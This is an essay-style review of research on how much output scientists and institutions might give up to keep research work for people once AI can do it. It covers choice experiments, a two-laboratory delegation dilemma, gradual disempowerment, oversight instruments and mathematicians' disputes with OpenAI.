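In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) quote Simon's question and try to measure how people answer it. They asked 800 Americans to imagine being managers who assign special projects to either an employee or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI, with a gap of at most 35 points either way. They also saw how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). Each participant made 63 choices.

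Participants were told that the accuracy figures already accounted for any extra effort a happy employee would make, and that each project would go to a different, randomly chosen employee. This ruled out some selfish reasons for caring about enjoyment, so participants who gave up accuracy were apparently doing it for the employee's sake.

Collins and colleagues had registered their plans for both experiments in advance. In the first, with 200 participants, they fitted this model to the choices:

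Probability of choosing the employee = σ(*a* + *b* × accuracy gap + *c* × enjoyment)

The accuracy gap is the employee's accuracy minus the AI's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The constant *a* allows for a general preference for people or AI, while *b* and *c* are the weights on accuracy and enjoyment. Both weights were clearly positive. Dividing *b* by *c* gives an exchange rate of 3.46 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy. If the AI's lead in accuracy grows by 10 points, the employee's enjoyment has to rise by about 35 points to keep participants equally likely to choose the employee.

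The other 600 participants also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes for the organization. The last column below divides 100 by the exchange rate, to show how much accuracy people would give up for a project that is much more enjoyable than usual rather than as enjoyable as usual.

| Stakes | Enjoyment needed per point of accuracy | Accuracy that 100 points of enjoyment offset |
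|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 34 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 25 |
| High | 6.11 | 16 |

People therefore still cared about enjoyment when the stakes were high, but they gave it only about half as much weight relative to accuracy as they did when the stakes were low.

They also cared more about sparing employees unpleasant work than about giving them pleasant work. In the first experiment, the exchange rate was 3.01 for projects that the employee would enjoy less than their usual work and 4.05 for projects they would enjoy more. Sparing someone a project they would dislike by 40 points was therefore worth about 13 points of accuracy, while giving them one they would like by 40 points was worth about 10. The difference also appeared at medium and high stakes, but not clearly at low stakes. If an efficient allocation moves a scientist from ideas she enjoys to checks she doesn't, it gives her the kind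 of work that people cared more about preventing.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. With no stakes specified, 13 of them had exchange rates significantly different from people's, and for 8 of those 13 it took more enjoyment to make up for lost accuracy. GPT-5 usually picked the more accurate worker, giving enjoyment only slight weight. Six models gave more weight to pleasant work than to unpleasant work, the opposite of people. The stakes also affected the models' choices much more than people's. Most models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low and less when they were high, and at high stakes five models never let enjoyment override accuracy. An institute that let a language model assign its research tasks would therefore be adopting an exchange rate it hadn't chosen, and that rate could change a lot if someone labelled a project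 "high stakes".

The human exchange rates are far from a reliable estimate of how much output people would give up in research. The participants were crowd workers, not managers or scientists, and nobody had to do the projects or live with the results. The projects had no content, so participants couldn't consider whether one was a cancer trial or a theorem. A real manager could also raise an employee's pay to make up for dull work. And the experiments measured enjoyment rather than autonomy, though a historian may want to choose her own archive even if she expects to be bored there.

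### What people pay to decide for themselves

People usually have a practical reason to decide for themselves, because they know what they want, and this makes it hard to measure how much they value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these two motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants worked in pairs on a project whose payoff depended on one person's choices and effort. One participant in each pair could keep control or hand it to her partner, whose interests differed somewhat from hers. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from her partner to hand over control.

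At exactly that level of effort, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option is then a gamble with known odds and prizes, and she later priced both gambles separately from any decision about control. If she cared only about money, the two prices would match. On average, people priced the gamble they got by giving up control about 17% higher, which means they had required a better deal before they would give it up.

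In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet either on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering one correctly. Participants also estimated both chances. Based on these estimates, they would have maximized their expected winnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15% of expected earnings for control. For example, someone who puts her own chance at 55% and her partner's at 60%, and still bets on herself, gives up about 8% of her expected earnings.

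People may also keep control because they are overconfident. In the 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose themselves 20% more often than people with accurate beliefs would have if they cared only about money. At least 34% of that excess came from a wish for control, but overconfidence could explain some of the rest. Similarly, a scientist who insists on choosing her own hypotheses may value the choice itself, or she may wrongly think she chooses better than the AI. If she is wrong, she should want to know how much output she is giving up.

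In the newest of these experiments, *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first asked each of 1,422 people a series of questions to find two lotteries that the person liked equally. They then measured how much the person would pay to pick between the two, or to have someone else pick. Although picking had no practical benefit, people paid an average of 5% of the lottery's value to do it themselves.

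People vary widely around the 5% average. About 54% would pay to choose, and on average they would give up 14% of the lottery's value. But 27% would pay *not* to choose, and the other 19% wouldn't pay either way. Suppose that making her own decisions costs a researcher 10% of her output. An institute that went by the 5% average would take the decisions away from everybody, although many of its staff would gladly give up the 10% to keep them. One that went by the 14% would force decisions on people who would rather avoid them. Both would do better to ask each researcher which she prefers.

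The average payment fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person's choice. People may therefore mind less about losing a decision to a machine than to another person. But handing a research programme to an AI system that has views about it may feel more like handing it to a colleague than leaving it to chance.

These amounts, roughly 5 to 17%, are much smaller than the 30% of findings that people in the worked example give up by spending all their time on ideas, but close to the 15% they give up by spending half their time that way. However, the stakes in the experiments were small and the decisions were soon over, whereas a scientist may spend forty years on the questions she chooses. More importantly, participants were giving up their own money. A researcher who keeps a task mostly gives up findings that other people would have used, so she is not necessarily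 entitled to give up as much as she would be willing to.

### Choosing to stop and being made to stop

How much people lose by giving up work also depends on whether they had a choice. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who don't work or don't need to. Unemployment usually makes people less satisfied with their lives, and lost income explains only part of the drop. Most retirees, by contrast, are about as satisfied as they were before they retired. But between 20 and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to stop, and their wellbeing falls much as it does for the unemployed. People who retired by choice report better physical and mental health than those who didn't, even when researchers allow for differences in earlier health, income and type of job.

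A study of mothers found the same pattern. How mothers fared depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who wanted to be at home but had to work for the money.

A mathematician who hands her proofs to AI because she would rather teach may lose very little, while a colleague loses a good deal if his department makes the same change for him, even though both end up with the same tasks. This is a reason to offer researchers the most efficient division of work before imposing it. Some will accept, and the institute then gives up output only for those who object.

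The comparison with retirement is loose. A scientist who moves from coming up with ideas to checking them still has a salary, colleagues and work to do each day. People who chose to retire may also have had more to look forward to than those who were forced out, and the studies couldn't fully measure any such difference.

Lottery winners better show how people weigh work against other things when they don't need the money. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, 85 to 89% of winners kept working, though the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million. Many used the money to work less, by cutting their hours or taking a few weeks of unpaid leave. So people often want to keep some of their work but not all of it. Research on volunteering similarly finds that older adults benefit from as little as an hour a week and gain little more beyond two.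 If doing research is at all similar, an institute could preserve much of the personal benefit by leaving people a small part of the work, and would lose far less output than if it left them most of it.

### Which tasks scientists want to keep

Surveys give some idea of which part that should be. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analyses answers from 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine, whom Nature asked in mid-2025 how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks. The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable with AI that tracks and summarizes the literature, but much less comfortable with AI that writes papers, analyses data or designs experiments. Another 34% was uncomfortable with all five uses, 16% was comfortable with all of them, and most of the rest didn't know.

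An Elsevier survey of 3,200 researchers had a similar result. The researchers mainly used AI to find and summarize papers and preferred to do the creative work themselves, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, a news article from Eindhoven University of Technology.

Neither survey shows that scientists would give up output to keep the creative tasks. A student may be uncomfortable with AI that designs experiments because she enjoys designing them, because she doubts that the AI does it well, or because she is afraid of breaking a rule. If she doubts the AI's ability, her discomfort should fade as AI improves. Both surveys also date from 2025, when AI was much worse at research. And what people say about autonomy in general may not predict how much they would give up for it. Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between the amounts people paid to choose and their scores on standard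 questionnaires about freedom and control.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks from everyday life and work, such as booking travel and managing money. Those who feared that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation. But many were happy for AI to do most of a task as long as a person stayed involved or made the final decision. If scientists feel the same way, they may care more about choosing the questions than about doing the work that follows, and an institute could often let them choose with little loss of output.

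A survey could ask scientists to assume that the AI does a task better than they do, and then ask how many findings, or how much of their salary, they would give up to keep doing the task themselves. The salary question would help because people are often more willing to give up other people's findings than their own money.

### Ten times as many AI hours

The amount of output at stake is also changing, because laboratories can add AI hours much faster than they can train scientists. If nothing else in the worked example changes, the totals are:

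| AI hours | Findings if people do only checks | Findings if people have only ideas | Findings lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 3,350 | 150 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 33,500 | 33,350 | 150 | 0.4% |

The loss stays at 150 findings because each extra AI hour adds three and a third, whatever people are doing. The laboratory could make up the loss with 45 more AI hours, an increase of 45% if it started with 100 but 4.5% if it started with 1,000. If an AI hour costs $10, people can spend all 100 of their hours on ideas for an extra $450.

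Collins and colleagues' exchange rates show how much difference this could make. If we assume, very crudely, that losing 1% of the findings is like losing a point of accuracy, then when the stakes are high, people would accept a 30% loss only for about 183 points of enjoyment, which is more than the scale allows. They would accept a 4% loss for about 26 points, roughly a quarter of the way from "equally enjoyable" to "much more enjoyable". If the loss were that small, even people who care mostly about results might let scientists keep the work of coming up with ideas.

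The share of output that people give up falls because human hours become a small part of the total, so it matters less what people do with them. With 1,000 AI hours, people who only come up with ideas add 17 findings to the 3,333 that the AI would have produced alone. Someone who wants to spend her life having ideas can do so and give up only a small share of output. But if she wants those ideas to make a difference to science, as Togelius does, they make less difference than they would have with fewer AI hours, and she still gives up the same 150 findings.

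### When the price doesn't fall

Giving up a smaller share of findings isn't always a smaller loss. If each finding is a treatment, the 3,350 that other patients received don't help the patients who would have received the missing 150. The share is a good guide to the loss only when each extra finding matters less than the one before. That is plausible for theorems, since mathematicians already have more than they can read, but not for cures for different diseases.

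The loss of output can also stay large when people and AI compete for something that AI can't produce more of. Suppose a laboratory has room for 500 experiments a year, and 10% of the AI's ideas work, compared with 6% of people's. If 100 of the experiments test people's ideas, the laboratory makes 46 discoveries instead of the 50 it would make by testing only the AI's ideas, a loss of 8%. More AI hours won't help, because the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test. If the AI improves until 20% of its ideas work, the loss rises to 14%, because each experiment on a person's idea now replaces one that is even more likely to succeed.

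The worked example treats human hours as free, but a funder awarding grants has to pay for them. Suppose an hour of a scientist's time costs $50 and an AI hour costs $10. For $50, the funder can buy one hour of human ideas, which adds a sixth of a finding, or five AI hours, which add nearly 17 findings. If the price of an AI hour falls to $1, the same $50 buys 167 findings. As AI gets cheaper, the funder gives up less output by letting scientists already on the payroll choose their tasks, but more by hiring scientists instead of buying AI hours.

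Time can be scarce too. If a vaccine project needs ten days of work by AI and then ten days of review by people, the review takes half the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the review takes ten of the eleven days. In an epidemic, people would then have a much stronger reason to shorten the review, even though it still takes ten days.

Output also falls if people insist on approving every finding. Suppose each approval takes six minutes, and people spend the rest of their time on checks. With 100 AI hours, the laboratory produces about 429 findings instead of 500, a loss of 14%. With 1,000 AI hours, people can approve only 1,000 findings even if they do nothing else, so the laboratory loses 2,500 of the 3,500 findings it could have produced. People who want the final say would spend much less time approving a line of research that leads to hundreds of findings than approving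 each finding.

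## Whether a scientific community can keep to a less efficient choice

All the researchers in a field might agree on how much output they would give up to keep part of the work for people. They may still end up delegating nearly all the work to AI, because each laboratory decides only for itself and has to compete with the others.

### Two laboratories

In an invented example, two laboratories compete for grants worth 4 in total. If they produce equally many findings, they get 2 each. If only one delegates its research to AI, it produces far more and gets all 4. A laboratory can instead hold back and let its people keep the part of the research they value, which is worth 1 to the laboratory on top of any grants.

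| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A delegates | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by delegating, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Neither director has made a mistake, but they have ended up with a division of research that neither wanted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

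The dilemma depends on how much the laboratories value doing the work themselves. If keeping it were worth more than 2 to them, each would keep it even if that meant losing all its grants. If it were worth nothing, they would be happy to delegate. The dilemma arises only if they value the work, but not enough to keep it if their rival delegates. Many researchers may be in this position, since people in the experiments on control gave up only about 5 to 17% of their earnings to decide for themselves.

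Real science resembles the game when researchers compete for something that doesn't grow. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists competing for funding, laboratory access and talent, and putting in effort in exchange for priority and reputation. Priority fits the game best, because only one party can be first. Funding sometimes doesn't fit, because it can grow. If a government, impressed by the extra findings, raised total grants from 4 to 7 when both laboratories delegated, each would get 3.5 and be better off than if both had held back.

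The game also leaves out everyone except the laboratories. Suppose that if both laboratories delegate, they lose 2 between them, but the extra findings are worth 10 to patients. An agreement not to delegate would then be a kind of cartel. Researchers who want help in keeping such an agreement first have to show that the findings they give up matter less than what they keep.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can often keep an agreement without outside help. Suppose each of two laboratories holds back for as long as the other does, and delegates every year after a breach. A laboratory that breaks the agreement gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. Breaking it is therefore worthwhile only if the two expect to compete, on average, for less than one more year. But the agreement holds only if each laboratory can see what the others are doing, which is much harder with 200 laboratories than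 with two.

In *Governing the Commons* and later work, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities keep such agreements. Törnberg (2026) draws on this work in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* to propose rules for groups of AI agents. He explains that communities can sustain cooperation through rules about who belongs, how members monitor each other, how they punish breaches and how they settle disputes. A scientific community would have the most trouble with rules about who belongs. Mathematicians could all agree to leave a famous problem to people, but an AI company that doesn't need their grants or jobs could solve it the next day. Mathematicians would still control whom they hire and what they reward, so they could protect careers much more easily than first discoveries.

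### Knowledge that employers don't pay for

In the game, both laboratories regret the outcome, but *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) describes how society can lose something valuable without any employer regretting it.

His example is a port. A customs specialist understands inspections, a terminal operator understands how to load ships, and coordinators understand how a delay in one place affects the other. Having some coordinators is efficient because they let everyone else do narrower jobs. But workers are also voters, and they use what they know from work to judge policies. A customs specialist can judge a new inspection rule, but judging a plan to expand the port requires knowing how the parts fit together.

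In Bonomi's model, two politicians decide how much effort to put into designing good policies. When voters understand policies better, a better policy wins more votes, so the politicians work harder. Firms ignore this benefit when they decide which jobs to create. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality. No single firm or worker has enough influence on an election to make it worth giving up profit or pay.

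AI changes which jobs are left. Suppose that there are two equally important kinds of knowledge, and that work takes half as long again when it needs both. Bonomi's formulas then give 75 coordinators for every 100 specialists. Now suppose that a firm has enough AI to do the work of either 50 specialists or 51 coordinators:

| | Specialists needed | Coordinators needed | Coordinators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
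| Before AI | 100 | 75 | 43% |
| AI does specialists' work | 50 | 75 | 60% |
| AI does coordinators' work | 100 | 24 | 19% |

The firm has AI do the coordinators' work because that saves one more worker than having it do the specialists' work. In the model, the workers it no longer needs find jobs in the same proportions as the jobs that remain. Output therefore rises by 41% instead of 40%, but the share of voters who understand how things fit together falls to 19% instead of rising to 60%. If every policy question requires both kinds of knowledge, and politicians' cost of effort rises with the square of their effort, they put in 43% less effort than they would have if AI had done the specialists' work.

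Bonomi proves a general version of this result. If AI saves only slightly more labour in the broadest jobs than in the narrowest, firms will use it in the broadest jobs, even though people would be better off if firms used it in the narrowest. He assumes that people in the broadest jobs understand policy better on average, that everyone benefits equally from good policy, and that there isn't enough AI to take over either kind of job completely. The difference in labour saved has to be small, because a large one could produce enough extra income to make up for worse government.

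There is little evidence that jobs affect understanding this much. Bonomi used a European Central Bank survey about inflation and the bank's role. Those who supervised a team scored 2.57 percentage points higher than similar workers who didn't, as did those who helped decide on investment or strategy. When he compared the same people in years with different duties, the difference was 1.3 points. He doesn't claim that the duties caused the difference. Even if they did, the effect would be much smaller than in the example above, where specialists understand nothing about questions that need both kinds of knowledge. The survey also doesn't test whether politicians work harder for better-informed voters.

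Bonomi's reasoning about externalities also applies to research, although he is writing about the whole workforce and scientists are too few to decide many elections. A society benefits from having scientists who can explain how the parts of a problem fit together, but a laboratory earns nothing extra by employing them. A laboratory is automating its coordinators if AI comes up with the ideas and interprets the results while people carry out set checks.

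Broader jobs aren't always better in Bonomi's model, though. When policies benefit some groups more than others, it can be better to leave specialists in narrow jobs and teach them about other things. A defender of efficiency could similarly argue that AI should do the research while society pays for people to have a broad education. That would be enough only if people can learn to judge research without doing any.

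### Losing influence without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government without deciding to give it up. These institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and vote. As AI takes over more of what people contribute, institutions have less reason to take account of what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

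Suppose a research funder has a panel of ten scientists who read applications. Each year one of them retires, and the funder saves money by having AI read that person's share. Each change affects only a tenth of the applications and is easy to defend. After ten years AI selects every grant, although nobody proposed that it should, and the funder no longer employs anyone with the experience to take over.

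This is plausible but not inevitable. The funder could count its human readers every year and stop cutting at five. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to set a minimum while the people who would enforce it still have some influence. If they are right, scientists will also find it harder to bargain later. Governments and companies listen to mathematicians partly because they need them, and may listen less once they don't.

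### Rules that people can check

A funder could resolve the two laboratories' dilemma by paying each slightly more than 1 for holding back. But a laboratory could take the money and delegate in secret. Suppose it gains 1 by cheating. If the funder catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 to deter cheating, which is over twice the value of all the grants. If the funder catches half, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. A rule that is easier to check can therefore be enforced with much smaller penalties.

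Heidari and Mohseni prefer to test what researchers can do and explain, because nobody can see how researchers work in private. They propose most of the instruments below, but not the AI-free venues.

| Instrument | What it protects | What it costs | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-use plans in grant applications | Human direction and understanding of a project | Paperwork | They can check that there is a plan, but not easily that the team followed it |
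| Labels for results nobody can explain | An accurate record of what people understand | Some of authors' and reviewers' time | Yes, by asking the authors to explain |
| Oral examinations | New researchers' skills | A lot of examiners' time | Yes |
| Funding spread over many questions | The range of questions | Findings from more promising projects | Yes, from the list of grants |
| Publicly governed AI models | Independence from a few companies | Public money, and output if the models are worse | They can check who governs the model, but not easily how it steers research |
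| AI-free journals and posts | Research that people do themselves | Whatever AI would have added | Only when someone watches the work |

An AI-use plan would say which phases of a project will use AI and how the team will keep its understanding and control of the work. Heidari and Mohseni compare it to the data management plans that many funders already require. Some researchers treat those as a formality, and they could easily treat AI-use plans the same way. A team might promise to interpret its own results, then have AI do it and present the interpretation as its own. The funder would learn more by picking a few finished projects at random and asking the teams to defend their conclusions in person, without AI. Checking 20 projects out of 1,000 wouldn't cost much, but each team would have only a 2% chance of being checked, so the consequences of failing would have to be serious.

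Labels seem to take little effort. They don't improve understanding on their own, but they let a field see how much it depends on AI. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood results it will accept. A field that set the limit at 30% would at least notice when the gap exceeded it. This makes labels one of the few defences against the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

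In oral examinations, doctoral students would defend their methods, analyse data in front of examiners and criticize work they hadn't seen before. If three professors each spent three hours a year on each of a department's 40 students, the examinations would take 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks of one professor's time. Passing would show that a student can do research without AI, but she could then delegate everything to AI for ten years and lose the skill. Job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers can test her again later, provided that the people asking the questions still understand the subject.

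A funder could support neglected questions to counter any narrowing of topics. If it moves 20 of its 100 grants from projects that would produce 5 findings each to projects that would produce 3, it gives up 40 findings out of 500, or 8%. The actual loss may be smaller, because funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. A funder can do this alone, so it doesn't face the two laboratories' dilemma unless it is competing with other funders to produce the most findings.

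*Publicly governed models.* If science depends on AI from a few companies, their design choices will make some questions easier to study than others. Heidari and Mohseni want models that are open or under public control, so that the scientific community can hold someone accountable for this influence. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November 2026 that up to 200,000 researchers would get free access to ChatGPT. This helps scientists who couldn't otherwise afford it, but they can study what they like with it only as long as the company continues the offer. If a public model is much worse than the commercial ones, however, a laboratory that relies on it will be at the same disadvantage as one that holds back from delegating work to AI while its rival delegates.

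*AI-free venues.* Weinreich's proposal to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI would protect the practice of mathematics more directly than any other instrument. Heidari and Mohseni oppose blanket bans because they would rule out legitimate uses of AI and encourage people to hide the rest. This objection is weaker for a journal that people join because they want to work without AI, since using it secretly would mostly defeat their own purpose. But if a department gives AI-free papers extra weight in tenure decisions, people who don't care about the practice have a reason to submit them too. The university then has to check more carefully as the reward grows. It could have candidates work on a new problem under supervision, but few important theorems can be proved in a single session.

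Heidari and Mohseni also think that journals will have to limit how many papers each author may submit, because AI can write papers much faster than people can review them. Törnberg designed another solution for journals whose authors are AI agents. Whoever runs the agents would earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. People could use the same system, and each laboratory would then have to do the reviewing it now leaves to others. But Törnberg warns that people may write superficial reviews to earn credits, so somebody would have to review the reviews.

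These instruments bind only people who want something from the institution that uses them. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that their recommendations are insufficient because AI companies now do science too and don't have to follow the scientific community's norms.

### Exceptions for emergencies

Sometimes a community should drop the less efficient choice. Heidari and Mohseni would already let doctors use an unexplained treatment once trials had shown that it worked. Their exception for emergencies, which they call an urgent-need track, also lets people hand the research itself to AI, including interpreting the results. It requires exceptional stakes, a democratic decision, disclosure, and priority for understanding the results later.

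A democratic decision takes time, and people can die during the delay. In the earlier example, keeping people involved in discovering a drug delayed it by a year, and 5,000 people died as a result. If a legislature spends three months debating whether to use the track, the track saves 1,250 fewer people, a quarter of the 5,000 it could have saved. The legislature could prevent most of these deaths by deciding in advance, for example that the track opens automatically when a new infection spreads beyond a certain point.

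Deciding what counts as exceptional is harder. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year. If that is enough, much of medical research qualifies, and exceptions would be common. If it isn't, someone has to explain to cancer patients why a new virus that kills a tenth as many people qualifies and their disease doesn't. There is more reason to hurry in an epidemic, because it grows and an early result saves more lives than the same result a year later, whereas a year's delay to a cancer drug loses about the same number of lives whenever it happens. But cancer patients could fairly say that this isn't a reason to go slowly on their disease.

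People can easily check whether the decision was democratic and public. The promise to understand the results later is easier to break, because the emergency will be over and researchers will have other things to do. A legislature could guard against this by reserving the money for that work when it opens the track. Even with these weaknesses, the track seems better than having no exception. As Heidari and Mohseni point out, people will set understanding aside for speed anyway, and it is better if they do so openly.

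### What institutions have done

Mathematicians have organized more visibly than most other scientists. In June 2026, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They describe researchers' freedom to shape the direction and methods of their own work as a strength of mathematics, and hold that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The declaration addresses governments and companies as well as mathematicians, but it can't compel any of them. In the two-laboratory game, a declaration helps if each laboratory would rather hold back than delegate once it trusted the other to hold back, but not otherwise.

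The European Commission also relies on advice. It published its guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024 and issued a fourth edition in October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni group them with guidance based mainly on research integrity, meaning accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification. Such guidance can stop people from passing off AI's work as their own. But it does little to preserve a particular division of labour, because a laboratory could delegate nearly everything to AI and still comply if it disclosed this and took responsibility for the results.

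The United States government has prioritized speed. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and instructed the Department of Energy to build a platform where AI trained on federal scientific data could test hypotheses and automate research. The department said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Officials choose the national challenges the platform works on, so people still direct it at that level. But the mission's headline goal is output, and the order describes a race for technological dominance. If other governments accept that they are in a race, they face the same choice as the two laboratories, with no funder above them to change the rewards.

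Mathematicians' dispute with OpenAI is the best test so far of whether a scientific community can influence a company that doesn't need its grants. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten AI-generated results, and mathematicians accused it of research misconduct (Howlett, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a protest against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies often announce solutions too hastily for anyone to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. They feared that producing answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

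More than 7,000 people signed the protest within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the protest to age badly, because what counts as understanding has changed before. No single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. He thinks it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This answers the worry that nobody will ever understand such proofs, but not the complaint about pace, since a group of mathematicians would also need time to interpret them.

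OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far larger and covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. If five mathematicians needed a month to understand each result, the whole set would take 155 person-years. The model used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing to produce each result.

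OpenAI said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how the system worked or how often it failed. Leech and colleagues give a success rate of 372 out of about 4,000 problems, but note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. The missing prompts make it harder for outsiders to judge what the AI system can do, which matters to anyone deciding how much to delegate to it, though the proofs can be understood without them.

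On October 26, OpenAI announced three more discoveries and a new way of releasing them. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study the results, and took their advice on how to release each one. It said it was changing its process in response to feedback from academics.

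So the mathematicians had some effect in less than three months. OpenAI's description of its manuscripts even resembles Heidari and Mohseni's distinction between verified and understood findings. But the changes concern how the company releases results and who explains them. They don't give mathematicians a veto over which problems it sets its models, so they can't protect anyone's chance to solve a problem first. The changes didn't end the criticism either. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

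Some mathematicians are now planning for a field in which proofs are plentiful. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, would let AI generate arguments and check details but keep people responsible for understanding results, judging their value and vouching for them. A community could probably keep to this division of work more easily than to a ban on AI, because a mathematician who refuses to use AI may lose her grants when her rivals use it, while one who explains AI proofs well loses nothing.

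### Is there a right to do research?

People who want to keep part of science for humans might also appeal to human rights law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". On its own, this phrase seems to protect people only as users of science, so an AI system that cured diseases would satisfy it as long as everyone could get the cures.

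The UN committee that monitors the treaty reads it more broadly, and says in its General Comment 25 (2020) that people also have a right to take part in scientific progress and in decisions about its direction. The committee includes ordinary people who do science outside the profession, and says that governments should actively help them as well as avoid obstructing them. Article 15 itself requires governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs.

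The right therefore covers doing research, but it guarantees less than Togelius or Weinreich would want. It protects a schoolteacher who studies beetles at weekends, but doesn't entitle her to a salary for this or to be the first to discover anything. A company that solves her problem before she does hasn't stopped her from working on it. The committee's comments carry authority but don't bind governments as the treaty does, and the United States has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

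The right to benefit can also conflict with the right to take part. If a government slows cancer research so that more people can take part, patients can object that it is withholding the benefits of science from them. The treaty doesn't set how much weight each right should get. Under the treaty, governments should realize its rights gradually, with the resources they have, which leaves them a lot of room to decide.

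The committee's reading supports collective self-determination most strongly. A citizen who never wants to do an experiment still has an interest in what scientists study, and a government can give her a say without reserving any laboratory work for people. Letting AI set research priorities without consulting the public would therefore be harder to reconcile with Article 15 than consulting the public and then having AI do all the research.
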